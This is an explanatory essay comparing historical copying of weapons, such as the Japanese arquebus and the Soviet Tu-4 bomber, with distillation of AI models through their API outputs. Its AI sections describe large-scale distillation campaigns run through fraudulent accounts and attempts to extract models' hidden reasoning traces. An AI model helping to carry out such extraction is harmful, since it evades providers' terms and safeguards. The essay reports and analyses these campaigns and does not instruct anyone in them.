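# Copying captured guns compared with distilling AI models through their outputs

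## What is being compared

Reverse engineering means working out how to make a thing by examining a finished example. Workshops and armies have long done this with weapons, since makers of better weapons seldom share their designs with rivals. Developers of artificial intelligence use a similar method called distillation, in which they train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities. Distillation can therefore be used to copy a competitor's model, and during 2026 American companies and government agencies accused several Chinese laboratories of doing so on a large scale.

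In both cases the copier works from a finished product, without its maker's help. But a copier can learn very different things from a captured gun than from an AI model's outputs.

### The two routes

The copied gun is the arquebus, an early shoulder gun loaded at the muzzle and fired with a burning match. A smith who has one can examine all of it. He can measure the bore, weigh the barrel, take the lock apart to see how the trigger brings the match down to the powder, and fire the gun to see what it does. He can then forge copies, compare them with the original and correct them for years without the maker's knowledge. The best-known case began in 1543, when Tokitaka, lord of the small Japanese island of Tanegashima, acquired two arquebuses from Portuguese traders and put local smiths to work copying them.

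The two guns copied on Tanegashima were bought, not captured, although guns copied in this way are often called "captured". The main source is the *Teppoki*, a chronicle of 1606. In the translation in *A Reconsideration of the Introduction of Firearms to Japan* (Murai 2002), Tokitaka bought the guns despite their exorbitant price. *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, from Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT), also describes a purchase. A monk wrote the chronicle some sixty years after the event at the request of Tokitaka's son, so it is partly family history, but the family had little to gain by turning a capture into an expensive purchase. Armies did copy captured weapons at other times and places. A bought gun and a captured one look the same to a smith, but a seller, unlike an enemy, may come back and answer questions.

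A laboratory that copies by distillation works from a model's answers rather than from a captured object. The most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, run on their owners' computers, and most outsiders' programs reach them through an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that carries a request in and an answer out. The laboratory writes many questions, sends them to the model, keeps the good answers and trains its own model on them. The model that answers is called the teacher, and the model that learns is called the student. A Reuters article in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), describes a small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a second OpenAI model, producing 10,750 training examples in two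 languages. They used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Commercial campaigns can be far larger, if the targeted companies are right. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic sells access to Claude and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, so it has a stake in how the public sees these figures. It also grants that distillation is ordinary, since developers regularly distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost customers less. The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI take a similar position in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026),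 which calls the technique legitimate and useful in research but objects to its covert use on American models.

A smith copying a captured gun and a laboratory distilling a model through its outputs both have to work out from the outside how the original was made. This differs from theft, since a spy who steals the drawings or an intruder who steals the model file already has that information. The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in 1974 in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.*, which held that trade secret law does not protect against reverse engineering. The court described reverse engineering as "starting with the known product and working backward" to the process behind it.

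The legality of distilling a competitor's model is disputed. Reuters reported that distillation is not illegal, but that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict training competing models on their outputs. In July 2026, American officials told Chinese regulators that some of the collecting of model outputs might be intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where theft had occurred.

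### Product, process and tacit knowledge

Product knowledge is knowledge of what a finished thing is, including its parts, shape and behaviour. Someone who buys a loaf from a good bakery and wants to bake the same loaf at home can learn a good deal of this by weighing and tasting the loaf, checking the thickness of the crust and the size of the holes, and reading the ingredients on the wrapper.

To bake the loaf she also needs process knowledge, or how to make it, including the ratio of water to flour, how long the dough rests, how hot the oven is, and the order of the steps. The loaf shows some of this. For example, a dark crust suggests a hot oven. Other steps leave ambiguous traces, such as a faint sourness that might come from a long rest in the cold or from a different yeast. The baker could write down the whole process if she chose to.

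The baker could not write down everything she knows. She stops kneading when the dough feels right, which she learned to judge over years of making dough. Skill like this, which people have but no product or document contains, is called tacit knowledge. People usually learn it by working alongside someone who has it. Some tacit knowledge can later be made explicit. For example, once someone finds that the dough is ready at a certain temperature, a baker can rely partly on a thermometer instead of feel.

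The Kewanee case shows how valuable the process can be. Harshaw Chemical, a division of the company that sued, began research in 1949 on synthetic crystals that detect radiation. At first it could only grow crystals less than two inches across. By 1966, after spending more than a million dollars, it was growing 17-inch crystals, which nobody had done before. Former Harshaw employees founded or joined a rival, Bicron, in August 1969, and by April 1970 Bicron had grown its own 17-inch crystal, taking eight months where Harshaw had taken seventeen years. The lower courts found that the former employees had brought secret processes with them. It is unclear from the case how much of the time saved was due to those secrets and how much to the employees' general skill, which they were free to use, but a customer who had only a crystal would have had neither.

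Both routes involve product, process and tacit knowledge. The smiths of Tanegashima could match the shape of the foreign guns before they knew how to close the rear end of the barrel, which required process knowledge. With an AI model, product knowledge is knowledge of how the model behaves, such as what it answers, how often it is right, and its writing style. Process knowledge covers the training text, its mixture and order, the training methods, and how to keep thousands of chips working on a single job. Tacit knowledge includes an engineer's sense that a training run is going wrong before the measurements confirm it. Developers have commercial reasons to keep the process secret, and they mostly do.

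### What a language model is, and what an outsider sees of it

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. It works in tokens, which are units about as long as a short word or part of a longer one. "Gun" may be a single token, while a rare word such as "arquebus" may take three or four. The model answers a question by predicting one token, adding it to the text, and repeating the process with the longer text until the answer is complete.

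A model's predictions depend on its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a model as layers of small processing units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, with connections between them. A weight is a number that gives the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model predicts wrongly, so that the error shrinks. Programmers don't set them by hand. The "72B" in the name Qwen2.5-72B means that the model has about 72 billion weights.

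For practical purposes the weights are the model. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model, study it and train it further. Some developers publish the file, and their models are called open-weight. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen2.5-72B, which is why the Shanghai researchers could use it as their starting point. A developer cannot recall the file once others have downloaded it. The owners of most of the strongest models keep the weights secret.

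Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text that is now often trillions of tokens long. This teaches it grammar, facts, programming languages and considerable general ability, but it is still awkward to use. For example, it may respond to a question by writing more questions. Post-training then turns it into a useful assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers to reproduce, or let it attempt tasks and strengthen whatever led to the successful attempts.

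According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, assembling the computing power, data and skilled staff to build a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The report also found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, and less from making models larger. A laboratory that distills a rival's model by training on its answers usually does so in post-training. The 10,750 examples from Shanghai would have been far too few to teach a model language, but they were used to train a model that Alibaba had already pretrained at its own expense.

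Through an API, a customer sees only her request, the text that came back and the bill. She does not see the weights, the training data or the calculations inside the network. Many recent models also write out a long reasoning trace before they answer, but most providers hide it or show only a summary. A trace would make good training material because it contains the steps as well as the result. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both say some distillers have tried to extract these traces. Outsiders have had no server logs or account records to check the most recent accusations against.

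The laboratory has less access to what it copies than the smith, who owns the gun and can saw it in half. The laboratory can only send questions to a model that its owner still controls. The owner can monitor those questions and close the account. The American agencies even advise companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, whereas a Portuguese trader could not change a gun after he had sold it.

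In another respect the laboratory is much better placed than the smith. A smith with two guns has only two examples to study, while a laboratory can keep getting new answers from a model behind an API, on any subject it chooses, for as long as it pays and the owner allows it. The answers are also text, so the student model can train on them directly, whereas the smith can't use a finished gun as raw material for another.

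### Three questions

The comparison is about how much of the original's capability passes to the copy. For a gun, this means whether the copy shoots as far and as straight, whether its barrel survives repeated firing, and whether the workshop can make a hundred more. For a model, the usual evidence is its score on standard tests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which models often do better on tests than in practical use. A student model that matches its teacher on a test may therefore fall short of it in practical use, so it matters which skills the test covered.

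A working copy does not show that the copier understands why the design works, could fix its faults, or could produce a better version. That knowledge may stay with the maker. The Shanghai researchers raised this worry about their own method, warning that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

The barrier that remains for a copier consists of the money, time, materials, equipment and skilled people it still has to find, and is best measured as a share of what the original developer spent. The sides in the present dispute disagree about how high it is. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside progress in engineering,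 algorithms, data and model design.

Part of that disagreement is about what counts as the cost of copying, since a copy may look cheap either because copying is easy or because the copier already had most of what the work required. Yaita Kinbei, whom Tokitaka ordered to reproduce the guns, was already a sword maker, and the Shanghai researchers began with a model that another company had pretrained.

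## How Japanese smiths copied the Portuguese arquebus

Within months of receiving Tokitaka's two guns, the smiths of Tanegashima could copy their appearance, but the copies were not working guns because the smiths did not know how to close the rear end of the barrel. The next year a foreign blacksmith came on a trading ship and taught Yaita Kinbei how to do it. The story comes from the *Teppōki*, which the Zen monk Nanpo Bunshi wrote in 1606, and most later accounts repeat it.

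### What a swordsmith could already make

An arquebus has a barrel, a wooden stock that the shooter holds, and a lock, the mechanism that brings the burning match to the powder. The match is a slow-burning cord, and guns that use one are also called matchlocks. According to MLIT's *Lock, Stock, and Barrel*, a blacksmith, a woodworker and a mechanic made the three parts.

Apart from the plug screwed into its tail end, the barrel required forging that swordsmiths knew well, since they also welded pieces of iron and steel together and judged the heat by eye. MLIT's *カラクリ、銃床、銃身*, a Japanese page on the same craft, describes the steps. The smith wrapped a plate of wrought iron around a hardened iron rod, called a mandrel, and forged it into a seamless tube. He screwed in the iron plug, smoothed the inside, and fixed the barrel to the stock with metal bands. Gunmakers later gave the most expensive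 barrels two extra wrappings of the same steel that went into samurai swords.

A smith could also take the lock apart and copy it piece by piece. On a typical Japanese gun, a spring drives a curved arm that holds the match. When the shooter pulls the trigger, the arm snaps down into a small pan of powder, and the flame passes through a hole in the side of the barrel to the main charge. In a version given by Samurai Archives, an online reference site, Yaita could not make the spring or the barrel, but Nanpo's account of the failure mentions only the barrel.

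Tsumura (2024), in *A Ship Arrived from an Unknown Country on a Fire-Bird Day*, calculates from the chronicle's dates that the ship stayed for at least two weeks, and its two head traders explained to Tokitaka's household how to use the gun. A Chinese passenger apparently translated their words into written Chinese, and someone on the island, probably a monk, translated that into spoken Japanese. Tokitaka practised until he never missed, and one of his retainers learned to mix the powder. The smiths therefore had a patron who could shoot well and judge their copies against the originals.

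### Closing the barrel

A barrel forged around a rod is open at both ends. When the powder burns, the gas pushes backwards as well as forwards, so whatever closes the rear end has to withstand the force of every shot, near the shooter's face.

The breech plug is a short threaded bolt that screws into a matching thread inside the rear of the barrel. Several turns of metal share the force of firing, whereas a plain plug hammered into the hole might work loose and fly out. The smith can unscrew the breech plug to reach the bore from behind, which helps him straighten and smooth it, and the owner can unscrew it to clean out burnt powder or remove a charge that failed to fire. Neither could do this if the smith welded the end shut.

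A smith can mark out a spiral on the outside of the plug and file the thread. The matching thread is inside a narrow hole, where he cannot use a file. He has to cut or press it with a hard, accurate screw, which he must make first. In one modern reconstruction, based on a picture of an old Japanese tool, the smith pushes a threaded rod into the end of the barrel, hammers the iron down around it to imprint the thread, and then corrects the imprint with a second screw. Swords have no screws, so Yaita's training would have given him little help here.

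It is still uncertain how the first smiths copied the arquebus. Hayashi (林, 2024), in *3次元CGによる火縄銃製作の可視化*, reconstructed matchlock making in computer graphics from historical research and the papers of the Inoue family, gunsmiths in the port of Sakai. He notes that gunsmiths guarded their methods as trade secrets and that many details remain unclear. Japanese sword forging has continued to the present, but gunmaking shrank after the Meiji Restoration of 1868, the smiths turned to blades and tools, and nobody alive has inherited the craft. Scholars can examine surviving guns but still cannot recover every step of how they were made.

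In Murai's translation of Nanpo, the smiths forged for months and got the shape very nearly right, but "did not know how to close one end". Nanpo does not mention a screw, but modern accounts take this to mean the threaded plug, because Japanese gunmakers closed their barrels that way. According to Nanpo, foreign traders came the following year with a blacksmith among them, Yaita eventually learned the method, and in a year or so the island had several dozen new guns. On this account, usable copies took about two years, so MLIT's claim that the smiths recreated the guns in less than a year can only be true of their shape.

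With two guns to copy, capable smiths reproduced nearly everything they could see and measure, but they failed for months at one threaded part because they did not know how to make it. In the story as it stands, a visiting blacksmith taught them this last step, so they did not copy the gun from the samples alone. They might eventually have worked out the thread themselves, but no source can settle that.

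Murai quotes a Chinese work on Japan, the *Riben yijian*, that supports the account of Portuguese teaching. In it, Zheng Shungong wrote that Frankish traders, meaning the Portuguese, first taught the people of Tanegashima to make hand guns. Zheng wrote in 1565, four decades before Nanpo, and had no reason to flatter the island's ruling family, but he may only have been repeating what sailors told him.

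Later versions give the foreigners a larger role. In *Europeans Begin Trade with Japan* (McCaskey, 2022), the second ship arrives with the latest gunsmithing equipment, which Tokitaka buys, whereas Nanpo mentions only the blacksmith. In the best-known story, which MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan* presents as legend, Yaita married his daughter Wakasa to one of the Portuguese in return for the secret of the threaded plug. Samurai Archives reports a different tale, in which the daughter was Tokitaka's and was given in exchange for the guns, the lessons or both. Nanpo's passage about the blacksmith doesn't mention a daughter. The legend is poor evidence for a marriage, but it suggests that people remembered the method as very valuable.

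### How far the sources can be trusted

Udagawa Takehisa (宇田川), a historian of weapons, distrusts the chronicle because the family commissioned it so long after the event. In *ふたたび鉄炮伝来論*, a reply to Murai, he argues that the chronicle celebrates Tokitaka as the man to whom Japan owed its guns. He also doubts that several people Nanpo names, including the men who supposedly carried guns to other provinces, belong in a story set around 1543.

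Tsumura makes a good case for the first part of the story. Japanese calendars gave each day a name from a repeating cycle of sixty, and Nanpo gives the ship's arrival as the twenty-fifth day of the eighth month, a fire-bird day. In that century, that date fell on a fire-bird day only in 1543. The match between dates and day names changed irregularly from year to year, and people did not normally keep old calendars, so Tsumura concludes that Nanpo must have used a record written in 1543. The festival on which Tokitaka tested the guns also has the right day name for that year. But Nanpo gives no such date for the traders' return with a blacksmith, so the evidence for the help with the breech plug is weaker than the evidence for the arrival of the guns.

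Murai puts both visits a year earlier, in 1542 and 1543, partly to fit Portuguese and Spanish accounts. Tsumura thinks those accounts describe other voyages. Nakajima (中島, 2009) considered the year unsettled in *ポルトガル人日本初来航再論*. Tsumura's newer calendar argument gives strong grounds for 1543, but the copying worked the same way whichever year is right.

The dispute over how guns reached Japan matters more, because it bears on whether every Japanese gun descends from Tokitaka's two. Firearms of some kind had certainly reached the region earlier. Varley (2007), in *Oda Nobunaga, Guns, and Early Modern Warfare in Japan*, cites a priest's diary of 1466 in which a visitor from the Ryukyu kingdom, now Okinawa, startled Kyoto by firing a gun. He also cites a chronicle in which a monk presents a Chinese gun to the Hōjō lords in 1510. Conlan (2003) adds that archaeologists found stone, earthenware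 and iron bullets at an Okinawan fort destroyed in 1458. Nobody knows exactly what these early weapons were like.

Udagawa goes further and credits the wakō, bands of smugglers and pirates who worked the coasts of East Asia, and especially their Chinese leader Wang Zhi, with bringing the arquebus itself to Japan. Part of his case is that Japanese matchlocks resemble Asian guns more than European ones. Tsumura accepts the resemblance, citing the firearms expert Tokoro Shōkichi, who compared the firing mechanisms and found that the Tanegashima guns matched a type from Malacca and Java. But the Portuguese had held Malacca since 1511 and would naturally have sold guns made there. Murai objects that Udagawa relies on Korean records whose word for firearms does not necessarily mean the arquebus.

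Wakō probably did bring guns to other parts of Japan, but the case that they, rather than the Portuguese, supplied Tokitaka is weak. If Tokoro's comparison is right, the "Portuguese" gun that Yaita copied was probably made in Southeast Asia, to a design that Asian gunsmiths had already adapted.

The two standard studies in English rely heavily on the traditional account. Lidin translated both the *Teppōki* and the chronicle of the Kunitomo gunsmiths, and argued in *Tanegashima* (2002) that Japanese gunmaking began on the island. Conlan, reviewing the book, called the translations accurate but thought Lidin relied too much on the *Teppōki* and the family's genealogy. Lidin conceded that the chronicle glorifies the family. Brown's older study, *The Impact of Firearms on Japanese Warfare, 1543–98* (1948), is more useful on how guns changed fighting than on how they arrived.

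### Negoro, Sakai and Kunitomo

According to MLIT, gunmaking spread to several regions within a decade, mainly around Osaka and Kyoto. At Negoro, a temple with its own warrior monks, Tsuda Kenmotsu had swordsmiths copy one of Tokitaka's two guns. In Sakai, the merchant Tachibanaya Matasaburō set up a gun workshop and earned the nickname "Musket Mata". The shogun, Japan's military ruler, gave blacksmiths in the inland village of Kunitomo a gun that the lord of Tanegashima had given him.

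The details of this story are uncertain. Udagawa doubts the place of several people in it, including Tsuda and Tachibanaya. If Tokitaka gave one original gun to Negoro and the other to the shogun, he had none left for his own smiths, so at least one of the gifts was probably a copy or came from elsewhere. Murase (村瀬) points out in a student thesis, *鉄砲の伝来と国友を中心とした伝播*, that the *Teppōki* does not mention the village of Kunitomo. Kunitomo's chronicle dates from 1633, and Tsumura thinks it draws on the *Teppōki* and adds to it.

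Gunmakers seem to have travelled as well as guns. In McCaskey's account, Tachibanaya learned to make guns at Negoro and then studied for more than a year on Tanegashima before opening his business. If so, he did not rely on taking a gun apart, and the method for making the breech plug could have reached Sakai the same way it reached Yaita.

The production figures vary enormously. Nanpo's figure of several dozen guns in the first year or so is the most believable early one, since a writer who wanted to glorify the family could easily have claimed more. The highest figures come from Fernão Mendes Pinto, a Portuguese adventurer who claimed to have been on the ship that brought the first guns. In a passage translated in The Christian Science Monitor's *How Firearms Came to Japan*, he wrote that the island had more than six hundred guns when he left, five and a half months after the first demonstration.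 He estimated that Japan had some 300,000 by 1556.

Pinto is an unreliable witness. Tsumura notes that most historians do not believe he was on the ship, and that he also claimed to have been in China or Burma around that time. Making his six hundred guns would have required a large workshop with smiths who already knew how to close a barrel. His figure of 300,000 guns is also well above modern estimates for Japan in the Tokugawa period, after 1603, which range from 150,000 to 200,000. In the 1550s powerful lords were still ordering guns by the hundred. Oda Nobuhide asked for 500 in 1550, and the Takeda asked for 300 in 1555.

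These orders fit MLIT's statement that workshops in many regions were producing hundreds of muskets by the 1550s. The Nippon Foundation dates the first recorded use of the guns in a Japanese battle to 1549, six years after they arrived. By the invasion of Korea in 1592, gunners made up about 30 per cent of the Japanese forces. Kunitomo employed more than 1,000 craftspeople at its peak. Japanese smiths therefore took around two years to make a few dozen guns, about a decade to establish the trade in several regions, and close to half a century to arm a large part of an army.

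### Powder, lead and drill

The gun was useless without powder, and a smith could not learn to make powder by examining the gun. Even a sample would have been little help to someone who did not know the recipe, because the proportions of the ingredients can't be seen once they have been ground together. The traders demonstrated the gun with what Nanpo calls a "mysterious powder", and Tokitaka had his retainer Sasagawa Koshirō taught to mix it. The recipe was still valuable in 1559, when guns were spreading among the lords and the shogun Ashikaga Yoshiteru sent the warlord Uesugi Kenshin a gun and a text on making powder, in the hope of his support.

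Gunpowder was made from charcoal, sulphur and saltpetre, a mineral salt that supplies the oxygen that burns the other two. According to the Nippon Foundation, Wang Zhi made enormous profits by bringing saltpetre to Japan from China and Siam, now Thailand. A Chinese work of 1562 that Murai quotes lists saltpetre and sulphur among the contraband that Wang Zhi shipped to Japan, Siam and other countries from 1540 on. Tokitaka's smiths could now make the gun on their island, but its owners still needed saltpetre from foreign ships to fire it.

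Lead for bullets raises the same question, which chemistry can help answer. Lead has several forms, called isotopes, and their proportions differ between ore deposits, so a laboratory can compare a bullet with ore from a particular mine. 別府大学文化財研究所's *大航海時代の日本と金属交易* (2014), a Beppu University volume on Japan's metal trade in the age of European exploration, builds on measurements of this kind by Hirao Yoshimitsu.

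People also could not learn from the gun how to use a hundred of them together. An arquebus takes a long time to load, so gunners who all fire at once are defenceless while they reload. Commanders had to work out how to group and protect the gunners and keep some of them firing. Brown described Japanese armies before 1543 as small, independent bands whose men fought hand to hand and more as individuals than as units. By Brown's account, then, using guns this way required a new kind of army.

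Later research has weakened Brown's starting point. Varley reports that the historian Suzuki Masaya counted wounds from battles between 1501 and 1560 and found that arrows, stones and other missiles caused about 75 per cent of them, and swords and spears about 23 per cent. Japanese soldiers were therefore already used to fighting at a distance, and Suzuki concludes that guns continued a long trend rather than starting a revolution. Varley thinks this conclusion underrates the organisation and discipline that gun units needed.

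The most famous example is the battle of Nagashino in 1575. In the usual story, which McCaskey repeats, the warlord Oda Nobunaga destroyed a cavalry army with 3,000 gunners who fired in rotating volleys from behind barricades. Conlan points to recent scepticism about these accounts and notes that at least twenty-five documents from 1563 to 1600 describe gunshot wounds, which is a better basis for judging what guns did. However well the volleys worked, Japanese commanders had by then had three decades to learn to use the gun.

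### What the makers changed, and why the design stood still

Japanese gunmakers soon developed their own designs. MLIT describes a distinct style for each region. Negoro made mostly large-calibre guns with eight-sided barrels, while Sakai made long guns with brass locks and supplied ornate weapons to regional lords. Makers on Tanegashima and in nearby Satsuma kept to slender guns with an internal lock spring, whereas several other centres used a simple U-shaped external spring. Kunitomo's smiths made their barrels narrower and lighter over the years and added screws to their locks, so they had mastered the kind of part that Yaita had once failed to make. McCaskey writes that many samurai thought the Japanese guns better than the Portuguese ones.

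All of these were changes to a muzzle-loading matchlock. European gunmakers replaced the burning match with a flint that struck sparks, and later with a small explosive cap, and eventually made guns that loaded from the rear. Japanese makers adopted none of this, and MLIT states that the matchlock remained Japan's only type of handheld firearm until 1854.

MLIT attributes this to the peace that followed the wars of unification and to the policies of the Tokugawa shogunate, which ruled from 1603 to 1868. The shogunate limited foreign trade, so fewer new samples could arrive, and it restricted the making and owning of weapons. In 1607 it took control of gunmaking at Nagahama, the district around Kunitomo, and forbade the smiths there to share their methods or move to other provinces. Later it paid them a stipend whether or not they made guns, which kept them in place but gave them no reason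 to invent anything. Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653 but about 500 a year by around 1700. Hayashi notes, however, that the Inoue family increased its output from the middle of the Tokugawa period while older Sakai firms declined.

The standstill is weak evidence that the smiths had copied the gun without understanding it, since they understood it well enough to make it lighter, simpler and stronger. But they had no customer who needed a different gun, and no steady supply of foreign guns to learn from.

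The shogunate's controls also led to a second case of copying, between Japanese. The northern domain of Sendai wanted its own arsenal and secretly sent craftspeople to Kunitomo to learn the trade. Sendai had fielded about 1,200 gunners in 1600, so it had plenty of guns its smiths could have taken apart.

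## Other weapons copied from samples, and why some copies failed

About twenty years before the smiths of Tanegashima began work, gunfounders in southern China copied a Portuguese cannon. Their task was easier because they already cast their own cannon and had help from Chinese men who had worked among the Portuguese.

### Portuguese cannon in Ming China

Tonio Andrade's *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) describes how ships of China's Ming dynasty (1368–1644) fought the Portuguese off Guangdong in 1521 and again in 1522, when they captured two Portuguese vessels and their guns. The Chinese called the guns *folangji*, after their name for the Portuguese, the "Franks".

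Gunners loaded most cannon of the time from the muzzle. A *folangji* had an open trough at the rear of the barrel, where the gunner wedged a separate metal chamber already filled with powder and shot. After firing, he replaced it with another, so a crew with several loaded chambers could fire quickly. Some gas escaped at the joint between chamber and barrel, which reduced the force of the shot.

Chinese founders had been casting metal guns for more than two centuries, and gunpowder was a Chinese invention. They lacked only the idea of the removable chamber, which is visible on the gun itself. But they also had help from Chinese men who had lived among the Portuguese for years and knew their methods of casting guns and mixing powder. A minor official named He Ru had made contact with these men, and Wang Hong, who commanded the Chinese forces, put them to work. The men may have been making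 copies before the captures of 1522, so it is hard to tell how much the founders learned from them and how much from the captured guns.

Government workshops were casting *folangji* within about two years of the second battle, and by the end of the 1520s they had made thousands, most of them small. The copies were good, and Ming armies used them for generations on ships and along the northern frontier. Chinese makers produced the design in sizes from heavy cannon to guns one man could carry.

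### Native American gun owners

Native peoples of eastern North America had far more samples than the Ming founders or the Japanese smiths, and for much longer. From the first half of the seventeenth century they bought European guns in large numbers, mainly with furs and deerskins. David Silverman's *Thundersticks* (2016) follows this trade across the continent and into the nineteenth century. Many Native men were better shots than the colonists they fought.

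They also learned to cast bullets, carve new stocks and mend locks, and some communities had their own forges. During King Philip's War of 1675–76, which a Native coalition under the Wampanoag leader Metacom fought against the New England colonies, English troops found and destroyed forges in Native settlements. But no Native nation is known to have made gun barrels or gunpowder in any quantity.

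Before a smith can forge a barrel, someone has to mine iron ore, smelt it and hammer out the impurities. Native peoples north of Mexico worked copper but did not smelt iron, so even a good gunsmith could not have closed this gap by studying a gun more closely. Saltpetre for gunpowder was also a problem, as it had been in Japan, but the Japanese had an old iron industry.

Native nations therefore depended on outside supplies for as long as they used guns. A shortage of powder contributed to the defeat of Metacom's fighters in 1676. Silverman argues, however, that this dependence did not let any one colony control Native nations, because they could usually get supplies from a rival empire or another trader. In negotiations their leaders often asked for gunsmiths and powder, and got them. They made no guns of their own because they lacked the industry, and they had little reason to take up ironmaking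 while the trade lasted.

### The Soviet copy of the B-29

The most thorough copying of a weapon on record is probably the Soviet reproduction of the B-29 Superfortress, the most advanced American bomber of the Second World War. In 1944 three damaged B-29s landed near Vladivostok after raids on Japanese targets, and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and did not want to provoke it. Von Hardesty, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, writes in Air & Space Magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* that the Soviet authorities interned the crews and kept the aircraft. Washington had already refused Soviet requests to buy or borrow heavy bombers.

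In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 and have it in production within two years. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), Tupolev's staff took one aircraft apart, kept a second on the ground for reference and flew the third to collect data and train crews. They measured, weighed, photographed and described every part and analysed its materials. Hardesty, in passages reprinted in the blog Bayou Renaissance Man's *A compelling story from aviation history* (2014), writes that there were about 105,000 parts, from which a thousand draughtsmen made 40,000 detailed drawings. His research drew on interviews and newly declassified documents, CBS News reported when he published it.

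Stalin wanted an exact copy because he reasoned that changing one part would force engineers to change the parts around it and delay the programme. Exact copying also made technical sense, since an engineer who reproduces every dimension does not need to know which ones matter. Tupolev had personal reasons to comply as well. The secret police had arrested him in 1937 on an invented charge of selling an aircraft design to Germany, and he knew that they might treat a harmless alteration as treason.

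Soviet engineers could not copy the B-29's aluminium skin exactly. Boeing had used sheet with a standard thickness of one sixteenth of an inch, or 1.5875 millimetres, and Soviet mills, which rolled sheet in metric sizes, could not produce it. Thicker sheet everywhere would have made the bomber too heavy, and thinner sheet would have made it too weak. The engineers therefore had to work out how much strength each part needed, which they could not learn just by measuring the panels, and then choose a suitable Soviet thickness between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres. The finished aircraft weighed only about one per cent more than the original.

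The Soviets did not copy the engine. Their factories had built American Wright engines under licence for years, and a Soviet engine of about the right power, the Shvetsov ASh-73TK, was available. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* notes that its cylinders resembled those of an American engine that the Soviets had made under licence. Technology they had bought earlier, with the maker's permission, therefore filled one of the largest gaps in the copy. The Shvetsov engine at first had some of the same faults as the American one, including fires.

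The gun controls were probably the hardest part to copy. The B-29's pressurised cabin could not have large openings for gunners, so they sat inside and aimed remote turrets with the help of mechanical and electrical computers made by General Electric. Many of the switches and small components were unknown to Soviet industry. Tupolev's team still reproduced the system, and fitted the turrets with larger Soviet cannon.

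Some 900 factories and research institutes worked on the project. At the first production plant, in Kazan, managers had to teach thousands of workers new skills, and everyone worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week. The first copy, named the Tu-4, flew in May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order. In August several Tu-4s flew over Moscow in front of foreign observers, who at first took them for the interned B-29s. Hardesty adds that the Soviets had barely got the Tu-4s ready in time, and that a passenger version in the same display flew with parts taken from one of the American aircraft.

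By 1950 the Soviet air force had more than 270 Tu-4s, and the factories eventually built 847. The Tu-4 was a good copy of the B-29, but it came late. The B-29 had gone into combat in June 1944, and the Soviets began replacing the Tu-4 with jets in 1954.

It is harder to say how much the copying saved. The United States spent about $3 billion on the B-29, more than it spent on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Soviet Union spent more on the Tu-4 than on any earlier aircraft, but gives no figure. Copying spared Tupolev the false starts of an original design and gave him a working bomber sooner than his own delayed project would have, but he still had to pay for factories, tools and trained workers.

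The Soviets also began with much of the necessary industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tu-4 BULL* states that by 1940 they had the world's largest force of four-engined bombers. The war then turned their factories towards smaller aircraft. They had fallen behind in electronics, plastics and pressurised cabins, and used the B-29 to catch up in all three at once. Hardesty and Air & Space Forces Magazine regard this modernisation of Soviet aviation as more important than the bomber itself.

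### The Sidewinder missile

The American Sidewinder missile, a smaller weapon, was easier to copy. It was the first successful missile that steered itself towards the heat of an aircraft's engine. In September 1958, during fighting over the Taiwan Strait, Taiwanese pilots fired Sidewinders at Chinese fighters. In the usual account, one stuck in a Chinese fighter without exploding, the pilot landed safely, and China passed the missile to the Soviet Union.

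Soviet engineers were already building guided missiles for fighters, but had nothing as simple or practical as the captured Sidewinder. They had a copy, the K-13, in service within about three years, and Soviet-allied air forces used versions of it for decades. Gennady Sokolovsky, one of the engineers at the Soviet missile bureau, later compared the Sidewinder to a university course in missile construction. The engineers could learn so much from it because they already knew the subject.

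### Gilli and Gilli on why copying has become harder

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that a state could generally copy its rivals' weapons before the First World War, but that this has become much harder since. Many scholars of international relations have assumed that a determined state can copy almost any weapon it gets hold of, and the Tu-4 and the K-13 might seem to support them. These scholars draw on the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's "advantage of backwardness", the idea that a country that starts behind can catch up cheaply by using what others have already worked out.

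They say copying a weapon is cheaper than inventing one only if the copier can build it without first creating a whole new industry and the maker's know-how spreads to others fairly easily. They think the growing complexity of weapons has undermined both conditions.

The numbers of components and lines of software are partial measures of a weapon's complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 used 5.6 million. Each added component can interfere with the others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts.

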